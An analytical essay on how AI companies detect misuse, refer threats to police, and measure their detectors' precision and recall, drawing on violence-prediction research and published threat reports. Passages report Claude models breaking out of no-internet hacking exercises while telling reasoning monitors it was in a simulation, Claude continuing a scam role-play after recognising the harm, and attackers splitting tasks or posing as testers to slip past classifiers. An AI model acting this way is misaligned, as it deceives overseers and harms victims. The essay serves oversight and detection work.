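OpenAI puts much of the blame on the rule. O'Leary wrote that the company had since adopted more flexible criteria, which do not require a stated target, means and time, and that it would now refer the account. But OpenAI said this after it knew how the case had ended. It also kept the word "imminent", although the attack came eight months after the ban. If the new criteria would have led to a referral in June 2025, OpenAI must be reading "imminent" quite loosely.

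O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun working with mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts on the criteria "several months ago", which was before the shooting. If the looser criteria were already in force by then, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had previously banned for violence. A new threshold doesn't affect closed cases unless somebody reopens them, and a model monitor could have searched the old files with fairly little effort.

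The reports do not explain the managers' reasoning. The Next Web presumes that they weighed the legal and reputational risks of reporting against those of staying silent, but gives no evidence of what they said. It is also unclear who normally made the final decision. Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse* describes a policy, which OpenAI published after the June ban, that allowed human reviewers to report imminent threats to the police, but in this case the decision reportedly went to senior management.

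Based on the public evidence, a looser rule or a different reading of the existing one would probably have led to a referral to the police. Another human reviewer might not have helped, since about a dozen people had already discussed the case.

A referral might not have prevented the attack either. In 1969 a student at Berkeley, Prosenjit Poddar, told his psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned Poddar, found him rational and let him go when he promised to stay away from her. The psychologist's superior then ordered that nobody take further steps to detain him. Two months later Poddar killed the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff.

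### Judging with hindsight

According to *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* (Turki, 2026), the premier of British Columbia said OpenAI had the opportunity to prevent the shooting. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police. Both men already knew what the user had gone on to do when they spoke.

Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how an event turned out consider that outcome more predictable than people who don't. LaBine and LaBine (1996) found a similar effect in a case much like this one. They gave members of the public descriptions of a therapist treating a potentially dangerous patient. People who read that the patient had become violent were more likely to call the therapist negligent, even though the therapist had acted the same way.

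Judging OpenAI's staff fairly would require comparing the Tumbler Ridge account with the others the company banned for violent talk in 2025. If experienced reviewers who didn't know the outcomes ranked it among the ten most alarming of several hundred, the managers' decision not to refer it to the police would be hard to defend. The decision would look more reasonable if the reviewers found 150 others just as alarming.

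### How well anyone can predict violence

Psychiatrists have had to predict violence for much longer than AI companies have. John Monahan reviewed the early research in 1981 and concluded that psychiatrists and psychologists were right in no more than one in three predictions of violence, even among patients who had been violent before.

Lidz, Mulvey and Gardner (1993) found somewhat better results. They followed 357 patients whom staff at a psychiatric emergency department expected to be violent, and 357 similar patients who had not raised this concern. Over the next six months, 53% of the first group and 36% of the second were violent. The staff's judgment was better than chance overall, but not for female patients.

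An actuarial scale replaces this judgment with a mechanical rule. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, or VRAG, adds up 12 weighted facts about a person, such as their age at the time of their offence, problems at primary school, alcohol abuse and a score for psychopathy. Its designers fitted it to data on 618 men from a secure psychiatric hospital in Ontario, 31% of whom committed a new violent offence over about seven years. The total places each man in one of nine risk categories. Nobody in the lowest category and everybody in the highest was violent again, though each of these two categories contained only a handful of men.

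Structured professional judgment is a compromise between an actuarial scale and unaided judgment. Its best-known form is the HCR-20, a list of 20 risk factors. Ten concern the person's history, five their recent mental state and behaviour, and five their future circumstances, such as where they will live and who will support them. The assessor considers every factor and then rates the risk as low, moderate or high, without having to add up a score. The list keeps the assessor from forgetting an important question, but the final rating is still clinical judgment in Meehl's sense.

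Min Yang, Stephen Wong and Jeremy Coid compared nine tools, including these two, in a 2010 meta-analysis. All nine predicted violence about equally well, but the researchers thought none was accurate enough to be the sole basis for preventive detention. In 2012 Seena Fazel and colleagues pooled results from nearly 25,000 people assessed with such tools. Typically, 41% of the people a tool classed as likely to offend violently did so, compared with 9% of those it classed as unlikely to.

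The difference is bigger when unaided judgment is included. Hanson and Morton-Bourgon (2009) reviewed 118 samples of sexual offenders and found that actuarial scales predicted new offences best, followed by structured professional judgment and then unaided professional judgment. When assessors overrode an actuarial score, the predictions became less accurate. This supports using some fixed structure for referrals, but it is weaker evidence for insisting on a formula than the general research on statistical rules.

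The objection to judging individuals by group rates also has a statistical version. Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007) argued that scores from the VRAG and a similar scale were "virtually meaningless" for one person. They used a standard formula for the margin of error around a group's rate, but set the group size to one. If half the men in a category became violent, the formula gives a range of about 5% to 95% for a single man in that category.

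The statisticians Peter Imrey and Philip Dawid replied in 2015 that the calculation makes no sense. One person either becomes violent or does not, so a sample of one will always give an enormous range, however good the scale is. Imrey and Dawid seem right, but choosing the right comparison group is still hard. The VRAG was built on men from a secure hospital, and its rates do not automatically apply to a teenager who types violent scenes into a chatbot.

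A chat log also lacks most of the information these tools require. Assessors using the HCR-20 normally read a person's records and interview them if they can, whereas OpenAI's reviewers may know nothing about a user's past violence, medical treatment or home life. But they may see private thoughts that the user would never tell an assessor.

OpenAI applies "structured criteria" to escalated cases and has behavioural experts help with the difficult ones, which sounds closest to structured professional judgment. That is a sensible model to borrow, but it is impossible to say how good OpenAI's version is, because the company has not published the criteria or any test of how well they separate dangerous users from harmless ones. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* criticised the company for giving little detail about the system.

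Some evidence suggests that conversations contain useful warnings. The US Secret Service and Department of Education examined 37 school attacks in a 2002 study. In 81% of them, at least one other person had known that the attacker was thinking about or planning an attack. Only 17% of the attackers had directly threatened their targets, so a rule that required an explicit threat would have missed most of them. Some attackers may now tell a chatbot what they would once have told a friend. But the study covered only attackers, so it doesn't show how many students talked about shooting people and never did.

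### One attacker in 10,000

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one user in 10 million will carry out a deadly attack, and that analysts find a group of users who are 1,000 times as likely to do so. That would be a remarkable achievement, but only one person in 10,000 in the group would be an attacker. If OpenAI chose all its referrals from this group, at its recent rate of about 800 a year, it would refer one future attacker about every 12 years.

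The psychiatric tools would do badly for the same reason. If a tool flagged 70% of the people who will be violent and 30% of those who won't, about half of its flags would be correct in a group like the Ontario patients, but only about one in 430 would be correct in a queue where one user in 1,000 will be violent.

Referrals can succeed much more often if they cover more than mass killings. Threats against a partner, a relative or a colleague are far more common, and the conversation may identify the victim. Rijo notes that OpenAI linked to two news reports when it said its referrals were disrupting violent plots, and one of them was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. OpenAI did not say how many of its referrals concerned specific people rather than broader plots.

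A low probability can also justify acting if the possible harm is great enough. A company that wants to minimise expected harm should refer a user when:

p × s × H > (1 − p) × W

- p is the probability that the user will attack.
- s is the chance that a referral would prevent the attack.
- H is the harm the attack would do.
- W is the harm of referring someone who would not have attacked.

If the police would prevent one in five of the attacks they were warned about, and an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful referral, the company should refer anyone whose risk is above about 0.5%. To justify referring everyone in the group with one attacker in 10,000, it would have to regard an attack as about 50,000 times as bad as a wrongful referral. Some people would accept that ratio for a school massacre. The answer also depends on how often a warning from an AI company prevents an attack, and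 nobody has good evidence about that.

A gentler response would reduce W and so justify acting on weaker evidence. OpenAI may already notify parents when it detects signs of acute distress in a teenager, and in April 2026 it planned to let adults name a trusted contact. These features are meant for users in distress. Relying on them for threats to others would be risky because the person notified could be a target. The Tumbler Ridge attacker killed members of her own family first.

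### What a wrong referral costs

The other case that OpenAI linked to shows how hard it can be to tell whether a referral was right. A 36-year-old farmer in Brazil had exchanged messages with ChatGPT for nearly two months. OpenAI alerted the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. According to InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a BBC report, police believed he planned to kill his eight-year-old son by 20 June. They arrested him on 19 June and found a noose and four bottles of unidentified substances.

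The head of the state's cybercrime police said everything the platform reported had proved true. The farmer denied meaning to harm his son, and his lawyer said he had only been talking nonsense to a chatbot. The farmer spent 54 days in custody. When the BBC reported on the case in September, prosecutors had not charged him, but the investigation was continuing. He had to wear an electronic tag and could not contact his son or the boy's mother.

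The referral may have saved a child's life if he was planning a murder. Otherwise, he lost almost two months of his freedom and contact with his son because of things he had typed. The evidence from the search makes the warning more credible, but a noose is at least as consistent with a plan for suicide as with one for murder.

The lawyer also complained that OpenAI had given investigators the farmer's messages without ChatGPT's replies. Those replies could matter a great deal, because a violent statement may be part of a story the chatbot helped write, or an answer to its question about the user's worst thoughts. An AI company that reports a user should send the police enough of the conversation to distinguish such statements from real threats, even if the chatbot's replies are embarrassing.

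A visit from the police can be deadly. In 2017, officers in Wichita, Kansas, shot and killed an unarmed man, Andrew Finch, at his front door after a hoax caller reported a killing and hostages at his address. An AI company is a more careful source than a hoax caller, but officers who expect to meet a would-be killer may be just as frightened. Someone could also type threats into another person's account to get that person into trouble. And people with violent thoughts may stop discussing them if they expect a chatbot conversation to be reported to the police, and then neither the chatbot nor anyone else can try to calm them down.

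These harms fall mainly on people outside the company. OpenAI is facing dozens of lawsuits over a referral it did not make, while a user whom the police visit and then leave alone is much less likely to sue. Its managers therefore have a reason to refer more people, much as American judges facing re-election became more willing to follow recommendations to detain. OpenAI already volunteers information far more often than governments ask for it in an emergency. It received 28 emergency requests for user data in the first half of 2026 and made 200-odd referrals in the following three months.

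The law could set a standard that does not depend on a company's fears. In the Tarasoff case, the California Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim of a dangerous patient. AI companies had no comparable duty in Canada as of late April 2026, when a government task force was reviewing how they report threats. A therapist has usually met the patient and has some training in judging the risk of violence, but a similar duty for AI companies could produce thousands of reports about strangers unless it covered only fairly specific threats.

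### A small team and a long queue

Even a good threshold doesn't help if nobody reads the conversation in time. The Brazilian police reached the farmer one day before the date they feared. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that has to search through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones. OpenAI says in *Helping people when they need it most* that it sends the conversations of users who are planning to harm others to "a small team" with the authority to ban those users, but it has not confirmed that the team is falling behind.

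A slight shortage of staff soon causes long delays. Suppose a team can read 1,000 flagged conversations a day and receives 1,100. After 30 days it will have 3,000 unread, and a new threat will wait three days if the team reads conversations in the order they arrive. After 100 days the wait will be ten days. The company can avoid this delay for the most alarming cases by letting a detector put them first, but the conversations that the detector underrates will then wait longest.

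OpenAI's long-term plan is to detect safety problems with fully automated systems and send only serious misuse and critical risks, such as plans to harm others, to a small team of reviewers it calls "highly vetted." This would protect privacy and give reviewers more time for each case. But they might never see the case of a user who describes violence without making an obvious threat.

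## Who notices new kinds of misuse

If investigators see only the cases that detectors flag, a company can miss schemes that nobody has described yet, because detectors work best on misuse the company already understands. Kahneman and Klein recommend algorithms only where changing conditions are unlikely to make them obsolete, but fraudsters and spies change their methods on purpose. Investigators can search for misuse that no detector covers, which is probably the best practical reason to employ them.

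In two of Anthropic's biology cases from 2026, researchers in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude used it to analyse and redesign venoms and toxins. One told it to keep the descriptions vague in progress reports. The biology classifier worked as designed but let most of this through, because Anthropic had built it to stop novices from getting help with known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and these projects involved new compounds that could become medicines or poisons.

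A classifier may still work when the wording of misuse changes but miss a new method. A model monitor with a broad rule, such as a ban on deceiving voters, might detect a trick that the policy's writer never imagined.

Many attackers also use familiar methods. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found no new tactics in its hacking cases, and Anthropic reported in September 2026 that none of its hacking cases depended on an entirely new technique. A detector trained on old attacks could still recognise the individual steps if it could tell an attack from a security test.

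### How four operations came to light

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes investigators' clearest successes. One criminal had used Claude Code to steal data and demand ransoms, possibly from at least 17 organisations in a month. Anthropic found the operation through "ad hoc threat hunting", in which analysts search for signs of an attack without waiting for an alert. It found a Chinese group the same way, during or after the group's nine-month campaign against Vietnamese telecoms companies and government databases. Anthropic doesn't say how long either hunt took. In response to the extortion case, it began building a classifier for such activity and a second detection method to feed its normal enforcement process.

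It is less clear who noticed the misuse in the best-known case. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a group that the company believes worked for the Chinese state used Claude against roughly 30 organisations. The operators claimed to work for security firms testing their clients' defences, and their software divided each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. In mid-September 2025, "the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection", but Anthropic doesn't specify whether software or an analyst noticed it, or how long the attack had been going on.

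At the campaign's peak, Claude was carrying out several operations a second. A simple counter could have detected that rate without analyzing the operations, but many legitimate customers also run automated agents at high speed. Anthropic's investigators spent the next ten days determining the extent of the campaign, banning accounts as they found them and warning victims. They confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. Anthropic then improved its hacking classifiers and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

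Outsiders can also provide the first clue. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an account, probably in Russia, used to write articles and social media posts about African politics. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from Meta, which banned the Facebook pages that posted some of the material. OpenAI could see the prompts, including instructions in Russian that the user attributed to a manager.

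Many of the articles carried the name of a Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI's investigators searched Norway's national research database and the university library and found no trace of him. His photograph matched one of a law student in St Petersburg. Neither fact was in the user's conversations, so a detector that read only those conversations could not have discovered them. OpenAI gives no timetable for the investigation and describes no new detector resulting from it.

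In the fourth case, a detector found the problem first, but people made the more surprising discovery. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made a virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. The classifier had already stopped the dangerous exchanges, but staff investigated further, partly because the application described the work as civilian although a military institute would carry it out.

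They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from regions where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Its developer had set up another company's model to answer sensitive questions that Claude would refuse. Anthropic finished the investigation and banned the accounts that month, but the operator returned within days. Anthropic says it is using the findings in new safeguards but doesn't describe a particular detector.

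A wider count gives investigators a large share of the discoveries, but far from all of them. These are the sources of first suspicion in two sets of Anthropic's published cases:

| How the case came to light | Ten cases, August 2025 | Nine influence operations, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat hunting or "investigations" | 2 | 5 |
| Tips from outsiders or public reporting | 2 | 2 |
| Detectors or other automated tools | 2 | 2 |
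| Not stated | 4 | 0 |

"Investigations" is a vague word, and some of those five may have started with a flag from a detector. One involved a French advertising agency that ran about 70 fake news websites. The network was exposed when its sites published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other. Noticing this required monitoring the open web, which software could have done.

One of the two tips in 2026 came from OpenAI, about someone who kept returning to its service after being caught. The tip led Anthropic to an account in Kenya that was producing political posts in batches of 50. A company that responds to such tips quickly may learn about new schemes with less effort than by searching for them.

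### Turning a discovery into a detector

An investigator's discovery is worth much more if it helps to catch later offenders. In a hypothetical case, an investigator spends 200 hours on a new scheme, and the company then builds a detector that catches 50 more accounts a month. If the scheme lasts six months, the work leads to 300 more bans, or about 40 minutes of the investigator's time per ban. If the attackers change their method after two weeks, it leads to only 25, or eight hours per ban. Counting only the cases that investigators close themselves would undervalue their work, but how much depends on how long the detector remains useful.

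In October 2024, Anthropic's automated checks banned two of four new accounts linked to a North Korean malware campaign before they had sent a prompt, and the operator abandoned the other two. The checks could act instantly because other people had already discovered the internet addresses and domains the operator used, which appeared in reports by Google and the security firm Silent Push. A group with new addresses might have got through.

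In Bangladesh, one man used 29 Claude accounts and a script called "fake_news_3.py" to produce political lies in fixed batches of 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 image prompts. Anthropic expected him to return, so it told other companies about the format and built detectors for his habits, which can be harder to change than an address. A detector that looked for exactly those numbers would raise few false alarms, but he could evade it with a small change, such as asking for 14 headlines.

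A broader detector would be harder to evade but would also flag more innocent people. The Kenyan operator, for example, used the same template to advertise shops. A detector that flagged every batch of 50 posts written to look spontaneous would also flag a lot of marketing. Engineers need the investigator to explain which features made the political campaign deceptive and which were just a convenient way to write posts.

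Some newly discovered cases justify building a detector for a whole category of misuse. Anthropic's September 2026 report includes six cases of work related to conventional weapons, a category its earlier reports did not cover. One group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but the group hid its purpose by spreading the work over many sessions. Anthropic has since launched classifiers for explosives and weapons development, but it does not say how many cases they have caught.

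A written policy can also cover a trick that recurs. After the case of the invented Dr Godsin, OpenAI exposed the fake Israeli "expert community" in August 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published that October, describes two more campaigns, which used false journalists and a think tank. By then, a model monitor could have had instructions to look for invented experts and institutions. People may be needed to understand the first such case, but they add much less by the fourth.

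### Software that looks for the unknown

Besides detecting known kinds of misuse, software can search for anything unusual, group similar conversations so that new patterns stand out, or follow up a lead as an investigator would.

Searching for anything unusual has a poor record in network security. *Outside the Closed World* (Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson, 2010) explains that machine learning is better at finding activity that resembles past examples than activity that doesn't, and that most unusual activity is harmless. An AI company would have the same trouble, since a novelist inventing a language and a chemist with an odd hobby both look unusual.

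Grouping similar conversations is more promising. Anthropic's tool Clio uses a language model to summarise each conversation, then groups similar summaries and names each group. Analysts can then look at the groups without reading every conversation. In a test by Tamkin and colleagues (2024) on about 20,000 artificial conversations, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. It also helped Anthropic find a network of accounts that was producing spam to manipulate search engines, although no single conversation had broken the rules.

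In 2025, Anthropic credited Clio with discovering a Russian-speaking developer who was using Claude to write malware. Samples appeared on VirusTotal, a public service for scanning suspicious files, within two hours of Claude producing the code. Anthropic doesn't say when Clio detected the developer, but a weekly review of new groups would have been too late to stop the malware from getting out. Malware is a familiar kind of misuse, so the case is better evidence that Clio finds things other detectors miss than that it can detect new schemes. A scheme run from a single account may never form a group large enough to stand out.

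The evidence on AI agents that investigate is more precise. In August 2025, Microsoft described Project Ire, an agent that takes software apart to decide whether it is malicious. Microsoft tested it on nearly 4,000 files that its other automated systems could not classify and that human experts would otherwise have examined. When the agent flagged a file as malicious, it was right 89% of the time, but it caught only 26% of the malicious files. It wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless ones.

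Those figures imply that more than half of the test files were malicious. If only 1% had been, the same error rates would have given a precision of about 6%. An agent like this could save some work for investigators who already have many suspicious files to review, but it would raise far too many false alarms if it searched ordinary traffic on its own. Models have improved greatly since 2025, so a similar agent would probably catch more today.

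Anthropic's investigators used Claude extensively to analyse data from the espionage campaign, after they knew which activity to examine. Claude can also notice misuse while taking part in it. In a few sampled exchanges from the fake dating apps, Anthropic found that Claude had identified the harm in its reasoning but kept playing the invented lover. This reasoning would have given investigators useful leads if a monitor had passed it to them. Anthropic does not say how often similar reasoning occurs in harmless role-play, so outsiders cannot tell how many false leads this would create.

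### The cases that never reach a report

The published cases probably make investigators look better than they are. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones, and it couldn't include schemes it never found. Its threat investigators also have little reason to write about a fraudster a classifier stopped in seconds or a promising lead that came to nothing.

Published reports prove that people can discover misuse that existing detectors did not stop, but they can't show that a company should hire more investigators rather than spend the money on better software. If investigators found ten new schemes in a year, the reports would look much the same whether there were 12 to find or 200. They would also look much the same whether the investigators followed 15 leads or 1,500, and whether or not they read the private conversations of thousands of innocent people along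 the way.

### Strange doesn't mean dangerous

Noticing that a case fits no known pattern is different from judging how much harm it could do. For example, both companies rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six according to how widely the content spreads. A Turkish firm used Claude to build a system with about a thousand fake accounts and plans for targeting voters in all 222 constituencies in Malaysia. The firm called the system "military-grade", but Anthropic put it in category two because it found no sign that the content had spread to real communities.

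The Russian operation in the Central African Republic reached category four, the highest rating among the eight operations Anthropic rated, largely by broadcasting on a local radio station. An investigator looking for new technology might easily have paid more attention to the Malaysian system. Anthropic also warns that the most automated hacking attacks aren't necessarily the most harmful. In several of its most serious cases, a human directed every step.

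One user's activity can contain both trivial and alarming claims. OpenAI banned a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to polish a report on the same campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. Investigators found matching videos on YouTube, none with more than four views. The user also described officers forging American court documents and posing as US immigration officials to intimidate a dissident. Those acts would be far more serious than a failed video, but OpenAI could not confirm all of the user's claims.

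OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes what appeared to be a new tactic, in which fictitious personas posing as Americans and Chinese immigrants encouraged an influencer who criticised the United States. An analyst had to know what earlier campaigns had looked like to recognise the tactic as new. The analyst would need to know different things to judge its importance, such as whether the praise led the influencer to make more videos or whether the videos changed any viewers' minds. Years of reading propaganda prepare an analyst well for recognising a new tactic, but help much less with judging its importance.

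Klein's fire officer could act on an uneasy feeling because leaving the burning house risked little compared with staying. An investigator who feels uneasy about an account can also look more closely without doing the user much harm, apart from the loss of privacy. Before banning the user or calling the police, though, the investigator has to estimate how likely and how serious the harm is, and finding strange accounts gives little practice at that. In its biology cases, Anthropic found enough evidence to ban the accounts for evading its regional restrictions, but it did not claim that the scientists meant any harm.

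## How to test a detector

When investigators uncover a scheme that every detector missed, the company learns about one failure but not how many others there are. To find out, it has to measure its detectors' errors on live traffic, where nobody knows the right answer for most conversations. Published error rates are little help because they mostly come from test cases the company chose.

### Precision is the easy part

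To measure precision, a company can draw a random sample of flags and have analysts decide which are really misuse. In the earlier example with invented numbers, two detectors together left about 5,900 flags a day. If analysts read 400 of them and find 60 cases of misuse, precision is about 15%. A different sample of 400 would give a slightly different estimate, so the company should also calculate a 95% interval, using a method that produces a range containing the true precision for 95% of samples. Here the interval runs from about 12% to 19%.

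Estimating a low precision requires a bigger sample. The first detector in that example produced 101,000 flags a day, and fewer than 1% of them were correct. A sample of 400 flags would contain about four real cases, and the confidence interval would run from 0.4% to 2.5%.

The sample has to be random. Analysts tend to open the most alarming flags first, so precision measured on the cases they have already read will look too high. As in ordinary review, analysts should record their verdict before they see the detector's score.

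The same sample gives the false positive rate. If 85% of 5,900 flags are wrong, the detectors wrongly flagged about 5,000 of nearly 100 million harmless conversations, or 0.005%. Only recall requires looking at conversations that no detector flagged.

### Why recall is hard

Suppose analysts read 30,000 random unflagged conversations and find no misuse. If a share m of all unflagged conversations is misuse, the chance of this happening is (1 − m)^30,000. That chance falls to 5% when m is about 1 in 10,000, which is therefore the 95% upper bound. (A good shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of conversations read.)

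If at most one in 10,000 conversations is a missed case, a detector monitoring 100 million conversations a day could still miss up to 10,000 cases a day. If it catches 950 cases a day, its recall could be anywhere from about 9% to 100%.

A detector that catches no misuse could easily pass this test. If there are 1,000 cases of misuse a day, a random sample of 30,000 conversations will contain none of them 74% of the time. Reading the sample would take about 2,500 hours at five minutes per conversation. To show that a detector misses no more than 50 cases a day, analysts would have to read 6 million conversations without finding one, which would take 500,000 hours and invade many people's privacy.

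### Reading the near misses

Most detectors produce a score, and a conversation that scores just below the threshold for a flag is more likely to be misuse than one that scores near zero. Analysts can therefore find more misses by reading more of the near misses:

1. Divide the unflagged conversations into bands by score.
2. Read a random sample from each band, taking a larger share near the threshold.
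3. Multiply each case found by the number of conversations it stands for.
4. Add up the results.

With 30,000 conversations to read, as before, the result might look like this:

| Score | Conversations a day | Read | Each case found counts as | Cases found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 4 | 40 |
| Middling | 1 million | 10,000 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
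| Low | 98.8 million | 10,000 | 9,880 | 0 | 0 |

The detector caught 950 cases and missed an estimated 40, so its recall seems to be 96%. If analysts found a single case in their sample from the bottom band, the estimate would rise by 9,880 misses and recall would fall to about 9%. Even if they found none, the band could still contain nearly 30,000 misses. That upper bound is worse than the one from the evenly spread sample because analysts read fewer low-scoring conversations.

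The method works well if the detector usually gives fairly high scores even to misuse it doesn't flag, but it works badly for a new scheme that the detector doesn't recognise at all. One remedy is to have a stronger model scan a large random sample of the low-scoring cases and let analysts read what it picks out, though that model will also miss some misuse.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) describes uneven sampling of the company's internal traffic, where monitors look for dangerous behaviour by Claude rather than misuse by customers. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), one monitor covers 25% of potentially consequential actions by common coding agents, 0.2% of other traffic in which Claude seems to use tools, and 0.02% of everything else. It makes sense to concentrate on risky actions, but ai.rud.is reports that the hacking incidents that led Anthropic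 to raise its estimate of the risk from its models all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. A harmful act confined to one exchange in that traffic would have a 1 in 500 chance of being sampled.

### Planted cases

Testers can plant cases with known answers among real ones. If they send 200 forbidden requests through ordinary-looking accounts and the detector catches 180, its recall on those requests is 90%, with a 95% interval of about 85% to 93%. Planting cases takes far less work than searching unflagged traffic, because the testers already know where the misuse is.

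The interval accounts for chance in the choice of the 200 requests, but not for differences between planted cases and real misuse. Suppose half of real abusers write the way the testers do, and the other half disguise their requests well enough that the detector catches only 30% of them. True recall is then 60%. Planting 2,000 cases instead of 200 would narrow the interval without correcting this error.

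Planted cases that resemble real ones are hard to create. Confirmed past cases are realistic, but the company often knows about them because a detector caught them, so they are likely to be easy to detect. A language model can write thousands of new cases cheaply, but Anthropic trained its weapons classifiers on synthetic examples, and those classifiers might do unusually well on more text of the same kind. People who have never seen the detector's rules can write less familiar cases, but they may lack a real attacker's skill or patience. A company could use all these sources and report the results for each separately, since a big gap between the results would be a warning.

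Testers should plant test conversations at the point where real ones enter the system, so that they test every stage. In Anthropic's internal monitoring, a second stage filters the conversations flagged by the first. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that this filter cut false positives by a factor of about 185 but in two cases discarded most of the true positives. A test of the first stage alone would have missed this problem. Someone also needs to keep a confidential list of the test accounts, so that the company doesn't report a tester to the police.

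Real incidents can also serve as test cases. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during hacking exercises that were supposed to have no internet access. It then checked which of its detectors would have caught them. The hacking classifiers shipped with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents. But new monitors that read Claude's reasoning would have missed the most worrying one, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation and the monitors accepted this. A user who claims to be a security tester might get past a misuse monitor in a similar way. Four incidents are too few to give a useful error rate, but they can reveal a weakness that nobody thought to test for.

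### Comparing two detectors

A company can also estimate recall by comparing two detectors. Suppose detector A finds 600 confirmed cases of misuse, detector B finds 500, and 400 of the cases are found by both. A caught 400 of B's 500 cases, or 80%. If A catches the same share of all misuse, its recall is about 80% and there are about 600 ÷ 0.8 = 750 cases in total. The detectors found 700 between them, so both missed about 50. Biologists use this method to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping.

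The calculation assumes that A is no more likely to miss a case when B has missed it. Two detectors that read the same words may well break this assumption, because a good disguise can fool both. If both missed another 300 disguised cases, the counts would be the same, but A's true recall would be 57%. OpenAI's checks on prompts and replies seem to fail on many of the same cases, so comparing them would overstate the recall of both. A text classifier and a tool that looks for shared payment details are more likely to fail independently.

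The estimate can also be too pessimistic. If A is good at finding scams and B at finding malware, their lists will hardly overlap, and the company will think it is missing more misuse than it is. The company can reduce this problem by doing the calculation separately for each kind of misuse.

### Outside attackers and late discoveries

Unlike planted cases, outside red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, show whether a determined attacker could get through. Their success rate doesn't show how much ordinary misuse a detector catches, because they look for whatever works. Mowshowitz thinks the UK's AI Security Institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. If so, a company that relied only on its own testers could badly overestimate its defences. Anthropic also pays other firms to watch public forums and black markets for signs of jailbreaks,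 to learn what real attackers are doing.

A staff member from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. None was as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. This is only partly reassuring, because if Anthropic had already found nearly all of the weaknesses, an outsider would be expected to rediscover known ones.

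Victims, the police and other companies also discover misuse. When they report an account, the company can check whether the detector had already flagged it. Suppose outsiders report 40 abusive accounts in a year and the detector had already flagged 26 of them. Its recall on these cases is 65%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 78%. Recall across all misuse could be lower, because attackers careless enough for outsiders to notice may also be easier for the detector to catch.

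A company can trace a case back only if it still has the conversation. Anthropic is moving towards keeping conversations with its most capable models for 30 days, including those of customers who wanted it to keep nothing. This would help it detect attacks spread over many requests, but 30 days may be too short for tracing. The supercomputing centre that Yang and colleagues studied took 53 days on average to find out what had happened in a successful attack.

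A late discovery can also prompt a search for similar cases. Anthropic's first search for break-ins covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set in which Claude had also had internet access. Staff noticed that set in August 2026, while gathering material for METR, and found the fourth incident in it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, first scanning for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. Finding all four is a good sign, though a search with a recall of only 50% would also find all four about 6% of the time.

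### When the labels are wrong

Apart from planted cases, most of these estimates depend on analysts who may be wrong. Suppose analysts recognise 80% of misuse and mistake 5% of harmless conversations for misuse. In a sample of 1,000 flags with 150 real cases, they will correctly label 120 of those and wrongly add about 42 harmless ones. The measured precision is 16%, close to the true 15%, because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. If the company knows its analysts' error rates, it can correct the remaining difference:

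true share = (labelled share − a) ÷ (b − a)

Here a is the share of harmless conversations that analysts call misuse, and b is the share of misuse that they recognise.

The same analysts would also make a test of recall unreliable. If they reviewed 30,000 harmless conversations that the detector hadn't flagged, they would report 1,500 as misuse. Each of those would represent more than 3,000 conversations, so the detector would seem to miss 5 million cases a day. A second analyst should therefore check every apparent miss without knowing the first analyst's verdict. This won't help when both analysts share a misconception, such as believing that a certain slang term always refers to drugs.

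### Changes over time and between groups

A recall of 90% measured in January may no longer hold by June, because attackers change their methods and companies change their models. Every update to a classifier is another reason to test again, since a fix for one attack can weaken the defence against another. Engineers need new test cases each time, because catching a planted case again proves very little once they have used it to improve the detector.

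It helps to keep one set of planted cases unchanged and hidden from the engineers, and to write another set each month based on recent attacks. If the detector starts missing the old cases, something has probably gone wrong with it. If it still catches the old cases but misses the new ones, the attacks have probably changed.

Precision is a poor measure of drift because it depends on how common misuse is. If the number of abusers in the earlier example halved, the first detector's precision would fall from 0.94% to 0.47%, even though the detector was as good as before.

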